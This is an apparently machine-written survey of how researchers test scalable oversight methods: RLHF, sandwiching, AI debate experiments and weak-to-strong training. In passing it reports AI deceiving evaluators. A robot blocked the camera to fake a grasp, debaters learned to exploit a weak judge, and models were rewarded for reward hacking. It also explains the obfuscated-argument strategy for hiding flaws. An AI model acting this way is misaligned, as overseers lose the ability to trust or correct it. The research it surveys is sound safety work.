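# How researchers decide whether alignment methods that bypass human evaluation work

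## Two places where people judge: the AI's output and the method

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Its everyday methods rely on people to judge whether a system's output is good. Researchers are also developing methods for work that people cannot judge because it is too long, too technical or beyond what anyone yet knows. Someone still has to decide whether those methods succeed, and so far researchers have done this by designing experiments and drawing conclusions from the results.

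### How human feedback trains a model

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things out and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it did. For a video game, the reward can be the score. For a task like writing a helpful answer, nobody knows how to write a formula for the reward, but someone who could not give a paragraph a meaningful mark can usually pick the better of two. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such comparisons into a reward. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it has become the predominant method for aligning large language models.

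Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed the technique on Atari games and simulated robots. A contractor watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to give every clip a number r that would predict those choices:

P(person prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

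If the reward model gives two clips equal scores, it predicts a 50 percent chance that a person will prefer either one. A clip that leads by one point has about a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and one that leads by two points has about an 88 percent chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The system then practises against the reward model, which can respond far more often than a person could. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

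The reward model is a proxy, something measurable that researchers use in place of the property they care about. It predicts what the contractors would pick, and their choices are only a guide to whether the system did the task well. Christiano and colleagues allowed for slips by assuming that a person answers at random 10 percent of the time. Random slips average out over enough comparisons, but if people keep making a mistake in the same direction, the reward model learns it as though it were part of the goal. In one of OpenAI's experiments, a robot was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping, and the evaluators approved. This is an example of evaluator failure, in which the person judging systematically approves bad outputs or rejects good ones. The researchers noticed this and added thick white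 lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the technique to GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. Their 40 contractors wrote example answers for the model to imitate, then ranked the model's own answers. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, then trained the language model to score well on it. They evaluated the result mainly with a held-out test, which scores a method on data kept away from its developers. Contractors rated answers to prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. They preferred the new model to a GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time, and people who had labelled none of the training data preferred it at about the same rate. So the model had not simply memorised prompts or picked up the quirks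 of 40 people. But this kind of test cannot reveal a mistake that nearly every rater makes, because the new raters make it too.

### When the evaluator cannot tell

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) describes RLHF's assumption that people can accurately evaluate what the system does as "a fundamental limitation". Most evaluators already cannot find every flaw in a large body of code or a scientific paper, and a model rewarded for approval may learn to tell them what they want to hear. Later experiments found that feedback training made answers more convincing without making them more correct. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike, one of the inventors of the 2017 method, describes the problem as two lines on a graph. The difficulty of the tasks that AI can attempt rises as AI progresses, while the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate stays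 the same. He expects RLHF to start failing after the lines cross. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard example of a task past that point, in which a model writes a million lines of complicated code. The person who asked for the code cannot tell whether it follows the instructions or is safe to run.

Researchers have proposed three main ways round this.

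AI-assisted oversight gives the evaluator an AI helper, which might, for example, point out a suspected bug for the person to check. It is the main form of scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

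Researchers who train a model on weak labels accept that some of the labels will be wrong. Burns and colleagues train a strong model on a weaker model's answers, hoping that the strong model will use what it has already learned to avoid repeating the weaker one's mistakes.

Looking inside the model means studying its internal computations as well as its answers. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) hope to use this approach to monitor systems for dangerous reasoning and predict what they will do in new situations.

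It is hard to say how much of this has reached practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. Yet *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) states that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including in safety evaluations, and that human operators may struggle to verify that oversight. Both can be true if the companies use simpler arrangements than the protocols in the research literature, in which case the people who check the oversight have even less published evidence to rely on.

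### Judging the output and judging the method

With any of these methods, people do less output evaluation, or do it with help. Output evaluation means judging a single answer, program or action that an AI system has produced. Researchers still do research evaluation, which means judging whether experiments and arguments show that a method works.

A household carbon monoxide alarm shows the difference. The gas has no colour or smell, so a homeowner cannot judge the air and relies on the alarm. But an engineer had to certify the alarm by putting it in a sealed chamber, letting in a measured amount of gas and timing how long it took to sound. She also had to judge which concentrations to try, whether to add steam and cooking fumes, and how many late alarms were too many.

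Someone testing a kitchen gas alarm in a chamber knows how much gas is there because she measured it, and it is the same gas that leaks into kitchens. Alignment researchers can often check a method against known answers too. It is much harder for them to make the test match real use, because the questions with known answers may differ from the ones nobody can check in exactly the way that makes the method fail.

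Sandwiching, an experimental design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and that Bowman and colleagues follow closely, involves both kinds of judgement. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. In the output evaluation, the participants work with the model, without expert help, until they are convinced that it performs the task properly. Experts then check the result. In the research evaluation, which is the purpose of the design, the researchers judge after several rounds whether the oversight technique is good enough.

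This distinction can be confused with the one the philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* between "output-focused" and "process-focused" evaluation. To decide whether a string theory textbook is accurate, one can read it and try to follow the physics, or one can consider the reputation of the professors who wrote it and how their peers reviewed it. Both are ways of deciding whether to trust the textbook. Research evaluation happens a step earlier, when someone asks for evidence that peer review catches errors in string theory at all.

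### The five points of judgement

Researchers make judgements at five points when they test an alignment method, and a hypothetical experiment can illustrate all five. Suppose a team has built a helper model that reads a program and directs a human reviewer to suspicious lines. The team hopes that reviewers with the helper will catch harmful code in million-line programs, but it cannot test this directly because nobody knows where the harmful code in such programs is.

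The team therefore begins by choosing the *stand-in*, a task with known answers on which to test the method in place of the task nobody can check. Here the team takes 200 programs of 500 lines each, plants a flaw in half of them and recruits students as reviewers. The students represent experts faced with work too hard for them to judge, and the planted flaws represent those a powerful AI system might slip in. Leike wants such a task to come from the real world, be too hard for people to evaluate unaided, and have known answers. Real tasks of that difficulty usually have no known answers, so he favours planting flaws. When he presented the idea, an audience member objected that evaluators might learn to detect signs of tampering rather than flaws, and Leike agreed that this was an open question. Early work on RLHF also had trouble testing the method where it was needed. Christiano and colleagues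 could score their method on games, where they knew the true reward and hid it from the system. Where no reward function existed, they could only watch the system and judge, and they noted that this was where the method would be useful.

The next step is *choosing the ground truth and metric*. Ground truth is the set of answers that researchers treat as correct when they score a method. The team treats its 100 untouched programs as sound, so if one has an unnoticed flaw, a student who finds it is marked wrong. The metric matters as much, because one helper might sort the largest share of programs correctly while another catches the largest share of dangerous flaws, and the team has to say which it wants. Burns and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that tasks people cannot evaluate will have no ground truth, and that they use correct answers only for the purposes of the experiment.

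The team then *decides which results count*. Two of the students turn out to have worked as professional programmers. The helper crashed in six sessions. It is also the third version, and the first two did worse. Leaving out any of this can be reasonable, but each omission changes the result. Bowman and colleagues had five participants on each of two tasks. On each task, one participant working without the model did far better than the other four, scoring 84 percent against their 57 on exam questions and 89 against 49 on reading comprehension. The researchers left both out because the design requires people who lack skills the model has. This is a good reason, but they needed the participants' scores to apply it. Held-out tests limit this freedom but don't remove it, since the researchers choose what to hold out. Burns and colleagues compared their methods with the correct answers many times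 during development, but chose to hold out their largest model and about half of their language tasks.

The fourth point is *reading the results*. Suppose the students sort 60 percent of the programs correctly on their own and 74 percent with the helper. One researcher concludes that the helper works. A colleague reads the session logs, sees that students with the helper spent twice as long on each program, and suspects that the extra time explains the gain. People can also agree on the numbers and disagree about how good they are. In the sandwiching experiment, people with the model beat the model alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided performance by up to 36. The researchers wrote that the approach "does not succeed fully, but the results are encouraging", but another reader could accept every figure and find the results discouraging.

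Last, the team is *extending the conclusion to cases nobody can check*, here from 500-line programs to million-line ones. It has no data on the million-line programs, so it must argue that the difference in length does not matter, or that it matters in a way it can predict. One reason Burns and colleagues give for caution about their own extension is that the errors weak models make today may differ in kind from those people will make when they supervise superhuman systems. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) raises the possibility that, for scalable oversight, explaining theoretically why a mechanism is robust matters more than validating it empirically. A proof would help, but researchers would still have to judge whether real models satisfy its assumptions.

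In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute reach a similar list by asking what would be left for people in an early stage of automation, with AI agents running many of the experiments. People would still judge how far results carry beyond the experimental setting, whether models are gaming the metrics, how representative the experiments are, and whether the evidence as a whole is enough. The researchers say these judgements are needed because nobody can safely test a powerful system where it could do serious harm, so alignment research has to work with proxies.

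### The worry, and a first reply

Researchers turned to these methods because people cannot reliably judge the outputs of very capable systems. But people also judge whether the methods work, using evidence they choose and interpret. If they make systematic errors in this judgement too, they could certify a bad method, which would then approve many bad outputs. Testing their judgement with another method only raises the question of whether that method works.

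The first reply is that certifying a method is a different task from judging each output, and may be easier. A team certifies a method once and can spend months on it, while the AI produces millions of outputs. The team can test the method on a stand-in task where the answers are known, so it doesn't need to be able to judge the AI's outputs unaided. Rival teams can also repeat the experiment and look for mistakes.

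OpenAI wrote in 2022 that evaluating alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it", especially with AI assistance. The reply depends on a slightly different claim, since research could be easier to judge than to produce and still be harder to judge than a single answer. Carlsmith is optimistic about evaluating the parts of alignment research that resemble ordinary empirical science, where people have a good record of telling sound work from unsound, and less optimistic about the parts that rest on thinking alone. Leike also believes that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to generate, but he warns that an AI system that earns approval for its alignment proposals has a reason to produce ones that look good to people and contain flaws they would struggle to find. He considers knowing which proposals people can really check one of the core unsolved problems.

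## Debate between AI systems, tested on judges who know less than the experimenter

An AI system might hide a flaw where people would struggle to find it. One response is to reward a second AI system for pointing the flaw out. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 and called it debate, and it is now the best-known form of scalable oversight. Researchers test debate on questions whose answers they know and the judge does not, and they have drawn quite different conclusions from fairly similar scores.

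### How a debate works

Suppose someone wants to know whether a character in a long science fiction story is lying, but has no time to read it. Two copies of a language model read the story. One has to argue that he is lying and the other that he isn't. Each writes an opening argument, reads its opponent's and replies, typically for three rounds. The person, who acts as the judge, then reads the exchange and picks an answer. If developers used debate for training, they would reward the copy that persuaded the judge, so both copies would learn to argue in whatever way wins.

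Debate is meant to favour the debater that tells the truth. A debater that invents a confession, for example, risks having its opponent quote the page where the confession should appear. The method therefore depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. If it is, the judge can reach the right answer by following the argument, even if they couldn't solve the problem alone. If lying is easier on some kinds of question, training on those questions will reward skilful liars.

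### Who holds the correct answers

An experiment on whether judges pick the truth needs a judge who doesn't know the answer and someone else who does. Sandwiching provides both. Cotra's example, which Bowman and colleagues retell, is medical advice. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any clinician, but also much debunked research and uninformed chatter. The test is whether people with no medical training can get it to give only sound advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. Clinicians then grade the result. Until they do, the non-experts are in the same position that everyone would be in with a system that outperformed the clinicians too.

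Bowman and colleagues relaxed this design for their 2022 experiment. They took the correct answers from two published sets of multiple-choice questions instead of having experts mark the work. MMLU contains exam questions from high school to professional level. QuALITY contains questions about stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes for each. Participants chatted with the model, with no second model to contradict it. They saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. The researchers acknowledged that this removed a major difficulty of scalable oversight, since people using a method in practice must recognise when it is reliable enough without being shown the answers.

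With the model, participants scored 75 percent on the exam questions and 77 percent on the stories, up from 57 and 49. They beat the model alone by about 10 points, even though it reasoned through each question 20 times and a scoring model picked the best attempt. Their lead would have been about 18 points if the model had answered directly. The team also combined the participants' answers, giving more weight to the confident ones. The combined answer carried the highest possible confidence on 84 exam questions but was right on only 81 percent of them. Detecting this overconfidence required the answer key.

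### Two experiments in which arguments did not help

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested a simplified debate with human writers. The writers read QuALITY stories in full and argued for either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one, with supporting quotations. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds with a story to choose between the two answers. Some got only the story, some also got the quotations, and some got the story, the quotations and the arguments. Workers did best with the quotations but without the arguments.

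The researchers suspected that the arguments had failed because neither writer answered the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they added a round of rebuttals, gave judges five minutes and kept only the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot. Judges with the story and quotations answered correctly 74.8 percent of the time. Judges who also read the arguments and rebuttals were correct 72.2 percent of the time, which was not a statistically significant difference. The team concluded that debate does not help with this kind of question, though it might help with highly technical ones.

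The judges in both experiments could read the story, but their time was limited. An argument helped only if it was more useful than the part of the story they could have read instead. In the next experiments, judges did not have access to the story.

### Hiding the story from the judge

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) also used QuALITY, but its judges saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations that the software had verified as genuine. The debaters and judges were 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from its debate team.

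The researchers compared debate with what they called consultancy, in which a single adviser argued for one of the two answers while the judge asked questions. They assigned the answer at random, so the adviser argued for the false one half the time. They designed this to imitate RLHF at its worst, when the evaluator cannot tell true answers from false ones. Judges were correct in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies.

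When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges scored 78 percent with debate and 80 percent with consultancy, which is not a significant difference. Taken alone, this was a negative result for debate between AI systems, the use Irving and his co-authors had proposed. Michael and colleagues attributed it to GPT-4's lack of skill. GPT-4 kept repeating quotations, and it lied so clumsily that judges did better when it argued for the wrong answer (87 percent) than for the right one (74 percent). The researchers expected debate to help once AI systems could argue and deceive as well as people. In effect, they judged that student debaters were a better stand-in for future AI than the AI of 2023 was.

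Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) soon found some support for this expectation in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They kept the hidden story and the certified quotations but used a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo. It wrote 16 versions of its argument for each turn, and a model picked the most persuasive. They also recorded how well judges answered when given only the question.

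| Experiment | Debaters or adviser | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Question alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | – |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | – |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Language model | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were. As debaters became more persuasive, the language-model judges became more accurate, because persuasion helped the honest side more than the dishonest one. In consultancy, accuracy fell as advisers became more persuasive. If this pattern held for far more capable models, debate would work better as models improved and the need for it grew.

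These scores are high partly because the judges start with so little information. Someone who has not read a story can only guess, so a few genuine quotations tell her a great deal. Khan and colleagues point out that without certified quotations, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge would have no way to find out. They also say that the strong and weak parties in their experiment differ only in access to information.

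Whether that is a good stand-in depends on what kind of advantage future AI systems will have over their judges. An assistant that has read 10,000 pages of company records is in much the same position as the debaters, since it can point to a page for the judge to check. An assistant that has found a subtle proof may not be able to settle the question by pointing to a passage, because the judge can read every line and still be unable to tell whether the proof works.

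### When the judge can see everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine sets of questions, with language models of various strengths as judges. On some tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. On others, including mathematics, logic and science questions, everyone saw the same material, but the judge was a weaker model than the debaters.

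Debate beat consultancy on every task, but it did not always beat a judge answering alone. Where the researchers hid an article from the judge, debate usually helped, but giving the judge the article helped more. Where nothing was hidden, the weakest judge and the judge that was as strong as the debaters both did better alone than with a debate. The researchers considered the two judges in between, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, the most informative. Debate helped GPT-3.5 by a statistically significant margin but made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0.

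Kenton and colleagues write that consultancy is probably easy to beat because the adviser is wrong half the time. They say strong evidence for debate would be a clear win over the judge answering alone, or a score matching that of a judge with the article, but "we see neither". They remained optimistic because they had only prompted models to debate, whereas the proposal is to train them. They also suspected that their judges' own training had prepared them to answer questions rather than to weigh arguments. Both explanations are reasonable, but another team could have presented the same findings as a negative result in its title, as Parrish and colleagues did with theirs.

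How the adviser's side is chosen can change the score even more. In consultancy, where the side is assigned at random, a judge who believes whatever the adviser tells her will be right 50 percent of the time. Kenton and colleagues also considered open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for the answer it believes. On the text tasks with no hidden article, the adviser chose correctly 84 percent of the time, so the same judge, just as gullible, would score 84 percent.

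The real judges were not far from this. In open consultancy, the adviser convinced them about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent challenged the adviser's choice, judges rejected wrong answers much more often, but they also rejected a few more right ones. These two effects can cancel out in the average over all questions. Kenton and colleagues thought that catching the stronger model's errors mattered most for training, so they counted this result in favor of debate.

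### A single score for every protocol

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that the judge's accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. A model in training responds to reward, so researchers should check whether an oversight method rewards telling the truth more than lying, not how often current models happen to tell the truth.

Their metric, the agent score difference (ASD), requires two runs of the same question. In one run the AI argues for the true answer, and p(true) is the probability that the judge then gives to that answer. In the other run the AI argues for the false answer, and p(false) is the probability that the judge then gives to the false one. The metric compares how well the AI does in each:

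ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

If the judge assigns a probability of 0.8 to an honest AI's answer and 0.6 to a lying AI's answer, the score is about 0.29, so the AI gets slightly more reward for being honest. The gullible judge assigns 1 to both, so the score is 0, however often the AI chooses to be honest. A judge working alone ignores the AI's arguments, so her probabilities for the true and false answers add up to 1. If she gives the true answer 0.6 and the false one 0.4, the score is about 0.41. In this example, the judge would provide a better training signal by ignoring the AI.

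The two probabilities also add up to 1 in a debate where both sides write at the same time, because the judge reads the same transcript in both runs, so the metric in effect measures the judge's accuracy. It mainly changes the assessment of consultancy and other methods with a single adviser. A small trial used 100 school mathematics problems and gave some of the AI agents a calculator, but not the judge, GPT-4o-mini. Debate scored highest, and consultancy scored below the judge alone. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that previous experiments had used a particularly weak baseline.

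A shared metric makes it harder for researchers to make a method look good by choosing a convenient method to compare it with. They still choose the questions, the models, the scoring rule and the kind of advantage that the AI has over the judge. A calculator is a narrow advantage, and nobody knows whether results from using one carry over to an AI system that reasons better than its judge. Researchers also need someone to supply the correct answers, because otherwise they cannot tell which run was honest. For their trial, the researchers replaced logarithms with a scoring rule based on squared errors, because a logarithm becomes infinite when the judge gives an answer a probability of zero.

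An average score can also hide the cases that matter most. Suppose honesty leads by 0.5 on 90 questions and lying leads by 2 on the other 10. Honesty still leads by 0.25 on average, but a model that learned to recognise the 10 questions would lie on them and be honest elsewhere. Researchers would have to decide whether to look for such questions and how many to tolerate.

The metric also relies on an AI told to defend a false answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues assume that today's models, given this instruction, imitate a misaligned system reasonably well. They warn that methods that do well on their benchmark may work only in subjects where correct answers are available.

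### Judges with opinions of their own

The judges in the story experiments had no prior view about which answer was right. Two later teams chose topics people already had beliefs about, often mistaken ones.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on factual claims about COVID-19. Debate raised human judges' accuracy by 6.9 percent overall, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3 percent. The researchers also instructed language models to judge as people with particular backgrounds and beliefs would. With debate, these models were right 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for human judges, and the researchers concluded that the models were more reliable overseers.

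Carro, Mester and colleagues came close to the opposite conclusion in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). They recruited 507 people and used scientific and technical subjects that few of them would know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants in each condition began with a false belief about the subject. In the debate condition, participants picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. In a separate group that questioned a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The researchers take this as support for people using debate to supervise AI.

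The debate group gained 16 points, but its members started below chance, so random guessing would have raised their score by almost nine points on average. Their final score of 57.6 percent on questions with two options was also far below the 88 percent that human judges reached in the hidden-story experiment. The comparison is rough, because those judges could rely on certified quotations and had weeks of practice, but it suggests that much of the earlier success came from the setting.

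Carro and colleagues doubt that debate will help AI judges. They gave five commercial models the same questions without planting any beliefs, and the models were right 85 to 93 percent of the time before reading anything. Debate significantly improved only one of them, GPT-5.2, from about 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85 to 79 percent, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Even then, it was right far more often than the human judges.

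The two teams reached different verdicts on AI judges partly because they emphasised different figures. The COVID-19 team compared judges' accuracy after the debate, and models did better than people. Carro and colleagues looked at how much the debate improved each judge, and people improved more. Final accuracy matters for choosing an overseer for today's systems, while improvement matters for finding out whether debate can help judges decide questions beyond their knowledge. Testing judges that already know most of the answers can reveal little about that improvement. Carro and colleagues cite Elasky and colleagues (2026), who found that debate without hidden information helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

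*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier work in which the strongest baseline was double consultancy, where a judge hears a separate case for each answer but the two advisers do not respond to each other. This baseline matters because debate might beat ordinary consultancy just by letting the judge hear both sides. If so, the back-and-forth that is supposed to expose lies would add nothing.

### From prompting to training

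In nearly all these experiments, researchers prompted models to argue. But debate is meant for training models, and training gives a debater many chances to discover what fools a judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) comes closer to training by testing debate as a way to assign rewards. A weak judge sees a problem and a stronger model's proposed answer, with or without a critic's argument, and decides whether the answer deserves a reward. One baseline is the judge evaluating the answer without help, which Kenton and colleagues had found much harder for debate to beat than consultancy.

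Carro and colleagues summarise two experiments from 2026 that trained the debaters. Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker judge raised accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. A team led by Kenton compared debate training with a standard method that trains a model on another AI's feedback. They reported the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Anyone who accepts the method must decide how much exploitation of the judge is tolerable, and on real tasks nobody would have an answer key to measure it.

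The same 2026 paper on weak judges describes a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. Debate had the highest success rate at a given difference in skill, but every game succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger relative to its overseer.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

An experiment can only reveal how judges fare against the arguments its debaters think of. Michael and colleagues admit that a dishonest strategy might exist that their debaters had failed to find, and that their judges' high scores could be partly due to this. Barnes and Christiano had already identified such a strategy in 2020, while studying debates between people, and concluded that the form of debate they were testing failed against it. (That debate cannot combine correlated evidence is a separate objection, which bears on plans to automate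 alignment research.)

The problem, which they called obfuscated arguments, arises in a more elaborate form of debate meant for questions too large for the judge to consider whole. Debater A breaks the question into smaller claims, and debater B picks one to dispute. A then breaks that claim down further, and the debaters repeat the process until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to check. If A is lying, at least one of the smaller claims must be false, and B should be able to lead the judge to it.

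*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates the flaw in this reasoning with Barnes's example about prime numbers. The example uses a huge number that is the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that it is not prime without finding its factors. Suppose A claims that it is prime and breaks the claim into 1,000 assertions, each saying that nothing in a different range of possible divisors divides the number. Together the ranges cover the possible divisors up to the number's square root, so exactly one assertion is false, the one whose range contains the smaller prime.

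B knows that A is wrong, but to prove it, B has to say which range contains the factor. For a large enough number, no known method can find the factor in a reasonable time. If B guesses, it will pick a true assertion 999 times out of 1,000, and the judge will check it, find nothing wrong and side with A. A wins because neither debater can find the factor, even though B is honest and equally capable.

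In the 2025 protocol, B is called the estimator and states how likely each claim is to be true instead of picking out a false one. In the prime number example, it could give the assertion about each range a probability of 99.9 percent. Together, those estimates imply that about one of the 1,000 assertions is false, without B having to say which. A, now the prover, has to challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and it cannot locate the factor any better than B can. A could try to hide the flaw again by breaking a claim into more pieces. The proof shows that B's probability will then be off by at most 1/q², where q is the number of pieces, or one in a million for 1,000 pieces.

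The proof covers strategies that nobody has tried, so it answers an objection that no set of accuracy scores could have settled. But a language model might not give the estimates that the proof requires of B, and an argument about whether a program is safe may not divide into claims as neatly as a range of numbers does. Kenton and colleagues noted that the theory behind debate guarantees accurate supervision only once training has brought the debaters to their best strategies. Researchers would still need experiments to find out whether training does this.

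## Weak-to-strong training and the score chosen to measure it

Debate is meant to help a weak judge reach the right answer. Weak-to-strong training instead trains a stronger model on the weak judge's answers, including the mistakes, in the hope that the model becomes more accurate than the judge. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested the idea in December 2023, using a small language model in place of people and a large one in place of a superhuman system. They also defined the score that later researchers commonly adopted.

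### Three models and one score

In SciQ, one of their language tasks, the model reads a simple science question and a proposed answer, then decides whether the answer is correct. The researchers split each dataset in half. They trained a small model, the weak supervisor, on the first half with the correct labels. This model then labelled the second half, getting some items wrong. The researchers trained a large model, the strong student, on those labels without showing it the correct ones. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. They called this copy's accuracy the strong ceiling and took it to represent "everything the strong model knows" about the task.

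The student might beat its supervisor because of pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from an enormous body of text. If the large model already knows some chemistry, the weak labels only have to indicate that the task is to pick out true answers.

Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how far this works:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the supervisor answers 60 percent of the test questions correctly, the student 81 percent and the ceiling model 90 percent. The student has closed 21 points of a 30-point gap, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.7. It would score 0 if it only matched its supervisor and 1 if it matched the ceiling model.

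Now suppose someone finds careless errors in the labels that trained the ceiling model, and that with better labels it would have reached 95 percent. The student never saw those labels, so it still gets 81 percent, but it has now closed 21 points of a 35-point gap and its PGR falls to 0.6. The poor labels had made the method look better than it was. Errors in the test labels are harder to correct for because they can shift all three accuracies at once.

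So nobody can calculate a PGR until people have settled which answers are correct. In one of the team's tasks, even the labels treated as correct were people's opinions. The student had to predict which of two ChatGPT replies a person had preferred, as a reward model does in RLHF. If the person had preferred a convincing reply with a hidden error, a student that chose the other reply was marked wrong.

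### What the 2023 experiments found

The models came from the GPT-4 family, then OpenAI's most capable, and their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. In nearly every pairing the student beat its supervisor, although it was trained only to match the supervisor's labels.

The size of the gain depended on the task. Across 22 language tasks, PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 0.4 when the supervisor and student were closer in size. On reward modelling, PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2.

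When the supervisor stayed the same, larger students had a higher PGR on language tasks but a lower PGR on chess. This matters for extrapolating to superhuman systems, where the gap between supervisor and student could be very wide. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports a pattern like the one in chess, with PGR falling steadily as the gap widened, and questions whether plain weak-to-strong training would work for superintelligent models.

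Burns and colleagues then changed the training to let the student disagree with its supervisor. They added a confidence loss, which mixes each weak label with the student's own current answer, rounded to yes (1) or no (0):

training target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's rounded answer

Suppose the supervisor gives a proposed answer a 30 percent chance of being correct, the student leans towards yes, and α is 0.75, the highest value the team used. The target is then 0.825, so training pushes the student towards a confident yes even though the supervisor leaned towards no.

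With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Burns and colleagues wrote in OpenAI's announcement that GPT-4, when supervised by a GPT-2-level model, typically performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. When the supervisor and student were close in size, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training, and it did not work on the ChatGPT preferences. Another technique, training a chain of ever larger models, each on labels from the one before, helped with chess but not with reward modelling. A third, training the student on the ChatGPT conversations first, without the preferences, added 0.1 to 0.2 to the PGR on reward modelling.

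The confidence loss also relied on the researchers knowing that half the correct answers in their datasets were yes, because they had balanced the data that way. They set the cut-off for rounding so that half the answers in each batch counted as yes. This choice of cut-off made little difference in most cases but a large one in a few. For unbalanced data, they recommend estimating the share of yes answers from the weak model's predictions, which may be wrong.

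When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, it often improved early in training and then got worse as it learned the supervisor's errors. Stopping training when true accuracy peaked raised PGR on language tasks by about 0.15 compared with letting training finish. But finding that peak requires the correct labels, so the team considered this cheating and reported the result only to show how much a better stopping rule might help.

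Burns and colleagues found their results "highly encouraging", but also concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. Both conclusions fit the numbers. The first gives more weight to the score of nearly 0.8 on language benchmarks, and the second to the score of 0.1 on reward modelling, the task closest to how developers actually align models.

### Replications, and a choice of ceilings

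The research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with openly available models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B, which is about 16 times larger. The team excluded four datasets on which all three models were almost perfect, because there was hardly any gap to recover. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 remaining datasets.

The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another). Burns and colleagues had also seen little effect at roughly these model sizes, so this does not refute their 2023 result. EleutherAI tried several other changes to the training, mostly without success, and suggested that the plain method might already draw out nearly all of the strong model's knowledge of these tasks. Whether that is right depends on why a student falls short of the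 ceiling. Some of its knowledge may not have been drawn out, or the ceiling model may have learned something new from the correct labels.

Researchers can also choose which ceiling to compare students with. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trained reward models on weak labels from one set of preferences and tested them on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of preferences. With a method called ANCHOR, the students did slightly better than the ceiling model on familiar preferences, by 0.11 points on average. On unfamiliar preferences, they scored 5.45 points below a model trained on correct labels for those same preferences. They scored only 0.23 points below a model trained on correct labels from the original set, which also did badly on unfamiliar preferences.

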